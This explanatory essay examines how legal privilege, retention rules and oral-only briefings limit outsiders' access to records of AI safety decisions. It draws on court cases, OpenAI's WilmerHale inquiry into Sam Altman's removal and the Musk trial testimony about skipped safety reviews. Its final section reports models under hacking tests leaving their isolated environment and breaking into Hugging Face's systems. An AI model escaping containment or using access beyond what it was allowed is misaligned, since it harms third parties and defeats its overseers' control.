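# How legal privilege and oral briefings limit verifiable records of AI safety decisions

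## What legal privilege protects and who can demand company records

Companies that develop AI systems test them for dangerous behaviour and then decide whether they are safe enough to release. When a decision goes wrong, regulators, courts and the company's own board try to find out what the company knew at the time. They depend on verifiable records, meaning records made at or near that time that someone outside the company can obtain and test against other evidence.

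US law gives outsiders strong tools for getting company records, but it lets companies withhold some records, mainly under attorney-client privilege. This is the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were made to obtain legal advice. A separate and weaker rule, work-product protection, covers material that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, such as a lawyer's interview notes. Courts developed these rules in cases about accidents, bribes and military contracts, and the rules apply unchanged to AI companies.

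### Which conversations count

A company can speak to its lawyers only through its staff, so courts had to decide whose words count as the company's. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In January 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win government business. Upjohn's general counsel, Gerard Thomas, sent a confidential questionnaire to the company's foreign managers, and company lawyers interviewed 86 people. Upjohn reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and sent a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The IRS then demanded the questionnaires and interview notes, and Upjohn refused.

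A federal appeals court had limited the privilege to a "control group", the senior people who would act on the lawyer's advice. The Supreme Court rejected that test. It reasoned that middle managers and junior staff can also get a company into legal trouble and are often the ones who know what happened, so a lawyer who can speak safely only with senior people will advise the company badly. The Court held that the privilege covered what Upjohn's employees had told company lawyers, because they had spoken on their superiors' orders, about their own jobs, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and the company had kept their answers confidential. The Court declined to set a general rule for later cases, which Chief Justice Warren Burger, who agreed with the result, thought was a mistake.

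Thomas's notes contained the employees' answers and his views on which answers mattered and what to ask next. An opponent can sometimes get work product by showing a substantial need for it and no way to obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. The Court required "a far stronger showing" for notes of what a witness said aloud, because such notes reveal how the lawyer was thinking. It did not decide whether any showing would be enough.

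*Upjohn* did not settle whether privilege covers an internal investigation that a company conducts for several reasons. In 2005, Harry Barko sued his former employer, the defence contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf. He alleged inflated costs and kickbacks on contracts in wartime Iraq, and later asked for the files of KBR's own investigation. A district judge read the files in private and ordered KBR to produce them, finding that defence regulations and company policy, rather than a wish for legal advice, had prompted the investigation.

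The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, threw that order out. Judge Brett Kavanaugh (2014) wrote in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* that when an investigation has both legal and business purposes, it is often impossible to classify it as one or the other. Privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, even if a regulation required the company to investigate. It did not matter that in-house lawyers were in charge, or that non-lawyers working under them did many of the interviews.

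Barko's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to review the case, arguing in their petition (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2014) that "significant" has no clear floor and that other appeals courts look for the primary purpose of a communication. One of the cases they cited for this, from the Fifth Circuit, seems to be about work product instead. But the courts do disagree, and Ramos, Eisenstein and Barnes (2018) also describe a clash with stricter circuits in *Kavanaugh On Attorney-Client Privilege*. The Supreme Court denied the petition. In 2023 it had another chance to give guidance, in a dispute over a law firm's mixed-purpose records, but it dismissed the case without deciding it, according to the column *Appeals court halts 'shockwave' attorney-client privilege ruling*.

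How far privilege protects an AI company's records therefore depends partly on where someone sues it. State courts also apply their own rules. According to a flag on Thomson Reuters's copy of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. U.S.* (1981), a California appeals court declined to follow the decision in 2003 on state-law grounds.

Federal appeals courts have recently been siding more with companies. The utility FirstEnergy hired two law firms to investigate after the speaker of the Ohio House of Representatives was arrested in a corruption case. Investors sued, and a district court ordered FirstEnergy to hand over the investigation documents, relying on the fact that the company also used the lawyers' advice for business purposes. The Sixth Circuit called that reasoning backwards in an early order, which Bloomberg Law quotes in *Historic Bribery Case's Privilege Battle Boosts Corporate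 Probes*. It said that how a company uses legal advice does not matter, as long as the company was seeking legal advice. The investors then argued that FirstEnergy had faced business demands at the time and no imminent legal crisis. The Sixth Circuit ruled against them on 3 October 2025 and reversed the district court's order, as Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) report in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*.

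### Where the protection stops

Privilege protects what someone told the lawyer, but not the underlying facts. An engineer who knows that a test failed has to say so if asked under oath, even if the engineer has also told the company's lawyer. In *Upjohn*, the IRS was free to question the employees who had communicated with the company's lawyers, and had already interviewed about 25 of them from a list the company supplied.

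This limit can matter less in practice than it seems to. The government complained that Upjohn's witnesses were scattered across the globe and that the company had forbidden them to answer questions it considered irrelevant, but the Court still protected the lawyers' notes. FirstEnergy's investors hoped to question witnesses about the investigation in depositions (sworn interviews before trial). According to Mealey's *6th Circuit Won't Rehear Decision Vacating Deposition Order Against FirstEnergy* (2025), the judges saw no distinction between such testimony and the law firms' documents. The investors can ask a witness what happened, but not what the witness told the law firm.

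Business advice is not legal advice, even when a lawyer gives it. Whether to launch a model on Thursday is a business question and whether the launch would break a contract is a legal one, but real messages mix the two. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed the drug company Boehringer for documents about a patent settlement, Kavanaugh upheld the company's privilege claim over its general counsel's messages. He applied the KBR test, which protects a message if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" for sending it. *SCOTUS Nominee's Latest Privilege Opinion a Win for Corporate Legal Counsel* (Presnell on Privileges, 2018) emphasizes the word "one", since legal advice need not be the only significant purpose. But copying a lawyer on an email thread does not make it privileged if nobody in the thread wants legal advice.

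A company can also waive its protection, usually by showing the material to an outsider. Most US courts do not allow selective waiver, in which a company gives privileged material to a regulator and keeps it from everyone else, though a few statutes make exceptions. Sharing facts is safer than sharing legal advice. Haynes Boone's *Importance of Attorney Oversight to Maintain Privilege Over Internal Investigations* explains that FirstEnergy did not waive its protection by giving government investigators and its auditors factual findings, as opposed to counsel's advice about them.

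Findings and legal advice are hard to tell apart. Another contractor, Fluor, told the government that improper conduct might have had a financial impact. An employee sued over the investigation and asked for the files. The district judge held that four statements of this kind had revealed legal conclusions and therefore waived privilege, but the Fourth Circuit overruled the judge. Cohen & Gresser's *How Sausage Is Made* (2021) criticises the appeals court for intervening mid-case, against what the firm considers clear Supreme Court precedent.

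A company also may not rely on legal advice in court while keeping it secret. If it argues "We released the model because our lawyers cleared it," it puts the lawyers' advice in dispute and opens it to the other side. A passing reference does not have this effect. KBR had an in-house lawyer testify in a deposition about its investigation, then cited the testimony when it asked for judgment without a trial. The district court treated this as a waiver, but Judge Robert Wilkins reversed that decision in a second *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2015). Steptoe's *In Barko Litigation, DC Circuit Reinforces Attorney-Client Privilege and Work Product Protection* adds that the ruling overturned a finding that Barko had a substantial need for the factual parts of the lawyers' work product.

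Finally, under the crime-fraud exception, privilege does not cover legal advice that a client seeks in order to further a crime or fraud. A version of the exception applies to work product too, and *Understanding the Crime–Fraud Exception to the Attorney–Client Privilege and Work Product Immunity* argues that the two should be analysed separately. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so bad judgment about safety does not trigger it by itself. An AI company loses the protection if it asks its lawyer how to deceive a regulator about a failed test, but not if it asks what its legal obligations are after a reckless but lawful release.

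### Keeping records and destroying them

A company may ordinarily delete old records under a retention policy, which sets how long it keeps them. But once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or an investigation, it must keep any relevant records, and its lawyers will normally issue a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting them.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), in its present form since December 2015, governs what a federal court may do when a party loses electronic information that it should have kept. The rule applies if the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and nobody can restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm. The judge may impose severe sanctions only if the party acted with "intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. These sanctions are presuming that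 the missing information was unfavourable, telling the jury that it may or must presume so, dismissing the case, or entering judgment against the party that lost the information.

That is a high bar, and it used to be lower. Before the change, several appeals courts thought negligence could be enough for a presumption against the party that lost the evidence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*. The drafters worried that litigants were spending excessive effort and money on preservation for fear of severe sanctions, according to their official note, which the e-Discovery Team blog reprints. The older law still applies to physical evidence, so in some courts a careless company may fare worse for losing a paper notebook than for losing a year of chat messages.

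Destroying records can also be a crime. Under 18 U.S.C. 1519 (*Destruction, alteration, or falsification of records in Federal investigations and bankruptcy*, reproduced by FindLaw), anyone who knowingly destroys, conceals or falsifies a record to obstruct a federal investigation faces up to 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started; the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *19.4 Obstruction of Justice*, covers an "actual or contemplated" one.

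Neither provision obliges anyone to write things down in the first place. A company that makes a decision in conversation, and hears about its consequences in conversation, has destroyed nothing. (Some newer statutes do require AI developers to keep particular records.)

### Who can demand what

A regulator can usually demand documents and question employees before anyone has sued, within the field the legislature has assigned to it. If the company refuses, the regulator generally has to ask a court to enforce the demand, which can be slow. The IRS issued its summons to Upjohn in November 1976 and lost in the Supreme Court in January 1981. A company can withhold privileged material from a regulator just as it can from a private party. But the regulator also has leverage, because the company may hand over that material voluntarily in the hope of lenient treatment.

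A litigant can demand relevant documents and take depositions only in a lawsuit, and normally only after it has survived an early motion to dismiss. The company must list the documents it withholds in a privilege log, with a short reason for each, and a judge can read disputed items in private. The log also provides some evidence, since it shows who wrote to a lawyer and when. But the process can be exhausting. Judge Royce Lamberth counted more than a decade of litigation, twelve opinions by three district judges and two appeals-court orders in Barko's case, which KBR won.

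In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, directors may inspect books and records for purposes reasonably related to their role, and the courts generally treat them as sharing the company's privilege. Shareholders have a narrower right of inspection. The company can still refuse a director if the board has openly set up a committee with its own lawyers, or if the director and the company have become adversaries. Because the privilege belongs to the company, a director who reads the legal advice may not publish it without the company's permission.

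### One release decision, seven traces

Suppose an AI company called Larkfield has a written rule against releasing any model that complies with more than 5 of 100 test requests to break into a computer network. Its new model complies with 12, and Larkfield releases it anyway. Three months later, criminals use the model in an attack on a hospital. Expecting lawsuits, Larkfield hires a law firm to find out what happened.

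The decision leaves seven traces. The first two are the test logs and a chat thread in which two engineers object and the head of research replies that the launch date stands. The third is an email from the head of product to the chief executive, copied to the general counsel, with the result and the launch plan. The next two come from the law firm's lawyers, who take notes when they interview the engineers and then give the board an oral report of their findings, with nothing handed over in writing. The last two are the board minutes, which record that counsel briefed the directors, and a paragraph on Larkfield's website stating that an outside review found the release consistent with the company's safety process.

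| Trace | Regulator with authority, or litigant with a live case | Director |
|---|---|---|
| Test logs | Yes | Yes |
| Chat thread | Yes, if it still exists | Yes, if it still exists |
| Email copied to a lawyer | Probably, perhaps with passages blacked out | Yes |
| Lawyer's interview notes | Almost never | Usually, barring a separate committee or a conflict |
| Oral briefing | No | Only by having been there, or by asking those who were |
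| Board minutes | Yes, minus any legal advice | Yes |
| Public summary | Already public | Already public |

The logs and the chat thread are ordinary business records. No lawyer helped make them, and sending copies to the law firm afterwards does not make them privileged. But if Larkfield's retention policy erases messages after 30 days, Larkfield probably deleted the chat thread before anyone had reason to expect a lawsuit, and it broke no general duty by doing so.

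The email is the record most open to dispute. If the head of product copied the general counsel only to keep a colleague informed, Larkfield should lose its privilege claim. If the message also asked whether the release would breach a customer contract, that passage is privileged, and Larkfield could try to withhold the whole email under the D.C. Circuit's broad test. In either case, Larkfield can still be questioned about the test result in the email.

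Larkfield's interview notes get the strongest protection of the seven, and even if disclosed, they would be weak evidence of what witnesses said. A lower court quoted in *Upjohn* called such notes "so little probative of the witness's actual words" that it protected them absolutely. The oral briefing is even harder to obtain. Privilege covers what the lawyers said, and a director who joins the board next year will find only a line about the briefing in the minutes. Because a privilege log lists documents, a briefing without paper may not even appear in one.

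The website paragraph is public, but outsiders cannot check it. It probably does not waive privilege under the reasoning in the FirstEnergy and Fluor cases, because it gives a conclusion about events and no legal advice. That would change if Larkfield relied on the review as its defence in court. An outsider who doubts the paragraph has to go back to the logs, the chat thread and the engineers' memories.

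### The case for candour, and the doubt about it

Courts tolerate this because people speak frankly to lawyers when they expect the conversation to stay private, and companies then find and fix problems they would otherwise miss. A Larkfield engineer may tell a lawyer in confidence that the head of research overrode the test. If any plaintiff could later read the interview, the same engineer might say very little, or the company might never hold it. In *Upjohn*, the Supreme Court also relied on earlier case law for the point that, if opponents could get at lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten". Kavanaugh accepted in the KBR case that privilege "carries costs" and may keep critical evidence from a court, but thought the benefit justified this.

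In *Upjohn*, the government argued that fear of liability already gives companies a powerful reason to consult lawyers, so they would do it without the privilege. The Court replied that the investigations would be shallower, and that the same argument would also justify abolishing the privilege for individuals, who have every reason to talk to their lawyers too. The second reply seems stronger, because the Court supported the first with a plausible account of incentives but no evidence of how companies behave.

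When the client is a company, the employee being interviewed does not own the privilege. Lawyers are supposed to explain this at the start of the interview, in what is called an Upjohn warning. In the Ninth Circuit's version, quoted in Barko's petition, the lawyers tell the employee that they represent the company, that only the company can waive the privilege, and that the employee may wish to consult their own lawyer. An engineer who understands this has good reason to be careful, since Larkfield could give the interview to prosecutors next month. According to the petition, KBR's employees never learned that lawyers were running the investigation, but Kavanaugh wrote that they did know the legal department was running it. If the petition is right, the privilege can hardly have been the reason they spoke frankly.

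The appeals court in *Upjohn* feared that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" and encourage senior managers to ignore unpleasant facts. The Supreme Court answered that the privilege leaves an opponent no worse off than if the employees had never spoken to the lawyers. That is true, but the Court was comparing a privileged interview with no interview, while critics compare it with an interview that takes place anyway and that a regulator can read. The right comparison depends on whether Larkfield would have questioned its engineers without the privilege, and how much they would have said. The difference matters most when the chat thread is gone and the engineers' memories have faded, because the lawyer's notes may then be the only detailed account left.

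## OpenAI's 2024 law-firm inquiry into Sam Altman's removal

OpenAI had an inquiry much like Larkfield's. In the winter of 2023–24, a law firm investigated why the board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and OpenAI published a short summary of the findings. Two years later, two reporters found that the lawyers had delivered those findings only orally. The inquiry was about trust between Altman and the directors rather than the release of one model. But some of the trouble between them concerned safety reviews, which the public knows about mainly from journalists and a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

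### The removal and the inquiry

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as a director. Four directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (Gerut, 2024) reports that hundreds of employees signed a letter asking for Altman and Brockman back, and that the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, openly supported Altman. On 21 November the board decided to rehire both men. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave up their seats, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

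The directors who had fired Altman made an inquiry a condition of leaving, Ronan Farrow says in The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. Farrow investigated the affair with Andrew Marantz for The New Yorker. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the inquiry, and on 8 December OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen two partners at WilmerHale, a large law firm with long experience of corporate crises, to conduct it.

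Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) called whether WilmerHale would write anything down a key question. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told the publication that boards like law-firm investigations because privilege protects the findings, and that companies generally don't benefit from publicizing them. James Park, a law professor at UCLA, thought secrecy might suggest that OpenAI had something to hide.

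WilmerHale finished its review in three months. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was over, that Altman would rejoin the board, and that three new directors would join it. It also announced a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI did not link these measures to any finding, so they may reflect what the lawyers found or may be routine changes.

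### What "did not mandate removal" settles

According to the best-known sentence of the summary, the old board acted "within its broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but "his conduct did not mandate removal". This means the directors were allowed to fire him but not obliged to, and it leaves open whether they made the right decision. OpenAI did not describe the conduct or identify the law, contract or policy that might have required his removal. The sentence could apply to a chief executive who had never misled anyone or to one who had repeatedly misled the board, though not badly enough to require removal.

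Gerut wrote that the review had found that the board should not have fired Altman, which goes further than the published wording. But she also noticed that OpenAI had not explained what caused the "loss of trust" or how it led to his dismissal.

The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons. The stated reason was Altman's lack of candour. Read literally, the finding means only that the directors had given their real reason, not that they were right about him. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) records Taylor telling reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, which similarly leaves open whether its judgement of Altman was correct.

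WilmerHale also concluded that the dismissal had not come from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of OpenAI's development. Fortune (2023) quotes a post that gives some independent support to the part about pace. In it, Toner wrote after stepping down that the directors had not been motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work. But the finding concerns only motives, and OpenAI could have skipped a safety review without that being the reason the board fired Altman. Safety and trust are also hard to separate. If a chief executive gives a false account of a safety review, the directors may stop trusting him, and a lawyer could classify the episode as a matter of either safety or trust.

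### Findings delivered by word of mouth

Farrow and Marantz published their article in April 2026. Farrow told The Verge that WilmerHale had kept its findings out of writing, saying "we confirmed that this was kept to oral briefings". Tech Brew also summarized the article as showing that the inquiry had produced no written report. OpenAI's announcement is consistent with this, as it says WilmerHale "briefed" the committee several times and does not mention a document.

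Other accounts seem to conflict with The New Yorker's finding that there was no written report. OODA Loop, a news and analysis site, wrote in March 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report and that OpenAI had not published "the investigation report", which implies that a report existed and OpenAI withheld it. Even people who accept The New Yorker's finding refer to a report. Farrow spoke of "the WilmerHale report" in the same interview in which he explained that nothing was on paper, and some OpenAI directors told him and Marantz that questions about "the integrity of the report" could make another investigation necessary.

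Most of these people probably mean the inquiry and its conclusions, since lawyers can report orally. The New Yorker's version deserves more weight than OODA Loop's, because its reporters investigated this question while OODA Loop was passing on the day's news, but it is not conclusive. When Musk later asked a court to exclude the inquiry, his lawyers attached a press release and some board resolutions but no report. However, they would not have had a copy if OpenAI had a privileged report. Even if there was no report, there were surely some written notes, since lawyers who interview dozens of people normally take them. WilmerHale's notes would get the strong protection that the Supreme Court gave the notes of Upjohn's lawyers.

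People also disagree about who heard the briefings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that everyone who joined the board after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that "an absolute, outright lie," in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Farrow thinks Altman's statement was untrue but allowed that Altman may have been misinformed. According to Farrow, the only people certain to have heard the briefings were the two committee members, whom Altman had helped to install.

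This dispute would hardly matter if there were a written report, because a director who had missed the briefings could use a Delaware director's inspection rights to request a copy. Since nobody wrote one, a director who joined OpenAI's board in March 2024 could only ask Taylor and Summers what they remembered or ask for WilmerHale's notes. Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use Delaware's inspection statute to demand the underlying documentation, which might get them some of the 30,000 documents.

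Even the scope of the inquiry is unclear. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, concludes from the article that Taylor and Summers had the lawyers look only at narrow claims of possible crimes, and he calls the investigation "mostly fake". OpenAI described a much wider inquiry, which covered the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board and others that WilmerHale found. A written report would normally state the inquiry's scope at the start.

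Keeping findings off paper can be reasonable. A document recording what named executives said about each other could leak, and anyone who sued OpenAI would ask for it. Witnesses may also speak more freely if they expect no written report. But privilege would probably have covered a written report too, as long as OpenAI kept it inside the company. Avoiding one gave OpenAI extra protection against a leak or an accidental waiver of privilege, but left later directors without a written report to consult. Farrow said many legal experts found the choice extraordinary, and he contrasted it with WilmerHale's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages. The comparison is a little unfair, since those were listed companies brought down by accounting scandals. Companies in other industries have also used oral reports.

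### The evidence order of 25 March 2026

Musk helped found OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Altman's dismissal was a side issue in the case, but in July 2025 a magistrate judge ruled it relevant and ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about it (Eslinger, 2025, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*).

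In February 2026 Musk's lawyers asked the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI had published a conclusion that favoured Altman but very little that Musk could use to challenge it.

Musk objected to the evidence on three grounds. First, he argued that it would be unduly prejudicial, and jurors could plausibly defer to a famous law firm. Second, he complained of selective privilege disclosures, meaning that OpenAI had revealed the conclusion while withholding the material behind it. Third, he objected that the evidence was hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, mainly because the person who made the statement can't be cross-examined about it. The summary involved several layers of hearsay, because witnesses spoke to WilmerHale, WilmerHale spoke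 to the committee, and the committee released the summary.

In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted the request in part. Witnesses could testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but OpenAI's witnesses could not testify that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". She reasoned that organizations relying on their lawyers is neither surprising nor controversial, so a general statement about it was harmless. But if OpenAI tried to strengthen its case by describing the scope or nature of the investigation, the court would need "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits: the board resolutions, the press release, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Mira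 Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

*Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) and other legal press coverage described this as a ruling that put the inquiry off limits, though the jury could still hear that lawyers had been involved. The judge listed Musk's objections about privilege and hearsay but did not rule on each one, and based her decision only on the prospect of a mini-trial. Privilege would still have made a mini-trial especially awkward, because Musk's lawyers would have wanted to know whom WilmerHale interviewed, what it asked and what it left out, and OpenAI could have refused to answer much of that.

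The judge was more explicit about hearsay in a parallel ruling on the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had looked into OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit public benefit corporation around October 2025 and had not objected to it. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the talks with the two offices had taken place but not how they ended. The judge found that the press releases were hearsay and that no exception applied. She noted that nobody from either office would testify, so the jury would hear a one-sided account that Musk could not test by cross-examination. She treated these two state investigations much the same as WilmerHale's, so her objection was evidently not that WilmerHale worked for OpenAI.

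The judge also excluded some of Musk's evidence under the hearsay rule: testimony that quoted a Wall Street Journal article about Altman's removal, and a former executive's posts about why he had left OpenAI. She allowed Toner's deposition testimony about an article that Toner and McCauley had written for The Economist, because Toner was answering questions about her own words.

Gonzalez Rogers did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege by publishing the summary, and she did not order OpenAI to disclose anything from the inquiry. But if OpenAI had relied on the inquiry in front of the jury, Musk would have had a good argument for seeing WilmerHale's interview notes. Because the order kept the inquiry's conclusion from the jury, OpenAI did not have to answer that argument.

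### What witnesses said about safety reviews

The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. The jury heard about the dismissal from people who had been there rather than from the lawyers' account.

The most important testimony on safety came from Murati, who had also briefly been chief executive after the board fired Altman. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board (DSB) reviews new models before release. In a recorded deposition played in court on 6 May, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no". Futurism's *Under Oath* also reports her answer.

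None of this was in OpenAI's summary. WilmerHale may have known about it, because it later interviewed Sutskever, who had described the same episode in a memo to the outside directors before they fired Altman. One section of the memo was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI lawyer.

Sutskever's memo does not independently corroborate Murati's testimony about this event, because its account came from her. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records his answers under oath to Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, on 1 October 2025. He agreed that the screenshots in that section of the memo had all come from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had been for or against that. He had thought he knew at the time, but only secondhand.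 He said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he still thought secondhand knowledge was a good reason to investigate further.

The claim rests mainly on Murati's account. She has a possible motive, since she now runs her own AI company, but she had made the complaint by the autumn of 2023, long before any trial. She was also not simply hostile to Altman. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she accused him of telling different people opposite things, but also that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the board for a fuller justification. Kwon's account would be the best check on hers. TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, an automated news digest and so a weak source, states that Murati went to Kwon after hearing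 Altman's version and made sure that the model went through the DSB anyway. If this is right, the episode is evidence about Altman's candour, not evidence that an unreviewed model reached the public.

If Kwon had been giving legal advice, OpenAI might have claimed privilege over his actual view. But whether a company's own procedures require an internal review sounds more like a business question.

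In one case, a required safety review does seem to have been missed. The New Yorker reported that Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing the review, and that Altman did not mention this in many hours of briefing the board. As McCauley was leaving a board meeting, an employee took her aside and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter was "kind of completely ignored". Mowshowitz, who quotes the passage, describes the product as an early version of GPT-4 that someone at Microsoft was testing, so the details are a little uncertain.

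This account comes from journalism rather than sworn testimony, but it involves a named director and a researcher speaking on the record. It is also the clearest example of the problem with separating safety from trust. The breach was a safety matter, and the board objected that a director had to hear about it from an employee after a meeting. Even if OpenAI's summary is entirely accurate, it does not reveal that the breach happened.

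Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so a jury might discount her evidence. According to Fortune (2026), the jury also heard from Toner and McCauley and saw texts that had survived from the days after the dismissal. In these ordinary messages, which were not written for a lawyer, Murati told Altman that things were going very badly.

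Some sworn evidence supports WilmerHale's finding that the old board acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced. He had not spoken to several people named in his memo because, he said, it had not occurred to him. He knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. When Eddy asked whether he had any reason to question the investigation's integrity, he said he had been too far removed from it to judge.

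### Sutskever's disappearing memo

The memo could easily have been lost, because Sutskever sent it to the three outside directors in a disappearing email. He testified that they, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. The 52 pages he assembled opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other.

He said he was afraid the memo would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used disappearing messages to protect a complaint about his chief executive, whereas people usually suspect a company's leaders of using them to hide what they have done. His reasons are understandable, but the effect on the record could have been the same as if he had been hiding something. If every copy had disappeared, the directors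 would have had only their recollections of a long document full of other people's messages, and Eddy would have had no text to take him through line by line.

A copy survived and became Exhibit 19 at Sutskever's deposition. Sutskever had also written a memo criticizing Brockman, and he testified that "various lawyers" had copies. His own lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, told him not to reveal what he had learned from his lawyers about who else might have one. Steven Molo, who was questioning him for Musk, objected that giving a document to lawyers does not make it privileged, which is correct as a general point. At the end of that day, Agnolucci gave a simpler explanation for why Musk did not have the memo, saying that his team had known it existed and had never asked for it. Molo disagreed and said he would take the matter to the court.

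Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. Any resulting bias would presumably favour OpenAI, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more credible. He also said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, a timescale that OpenAI's phrase "breakdown in trust" does not indicate.

### Altman's answer and the verdict

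Altman has partly conceded the general criticism. Farrow told The Verge that Altman attributes his behaviour to a wish to please people and an aversion to conflict. According to Farrow, Altman accepts that this caused problems, particularly earlier in his career, and says he has moved past it or is trying to. OpenAI disputes other points in The New Yorker's account, including how the minutes recorded one director's vote. When Altman testified in May, Musk's lawyers used evidence from Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack his credibility. Altman told the jury that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

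On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the time limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. The jury also did not decide who was telling the truth, including whether Altman had misled Murati about the DSB.

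Much of this evidence therefore became public through a lawsuit that failed because it was filed too late. If the court had dismissed the case on that ground at the start, Murati and Sutskever might never have testified. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Fortune reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether Musk had met the deadline was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

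## OpenAI's Hugging Face breach and the outside reviews of it

The public saw only a few sentences about WilmerHale's findings on Altman. It got much more detail about the Hugging Face breach, a serious safety failure in the summer of 2026. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report, and outside researchers published a 91-page review on the same day. Readers can follow what OpenAI's models did almost hour by hour, but they still cannot find out which people at OpenAI saw the early warnings or why the work continued.

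In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. OpenAI meant to keep the models off the internet and isolated from one another, but they left the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July they entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, carried out a small part.

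### Two reports on the same day

In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report, prepared with external advisors and overseen by the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. The report, published on 26 August, names no individual authors. OpenAI's investigators could presumably consult any log or employee, and OpenAI wrote that they had studied records of millions of model runs. The report marks no redactions, though it calls one affected company "Organization 1" and names no employee. OpenAI controlled the final text. An internal group of safety leaders and the board committee reviewed the investigation, and the security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings, but the report contains no separate statement from CrowdStrike.

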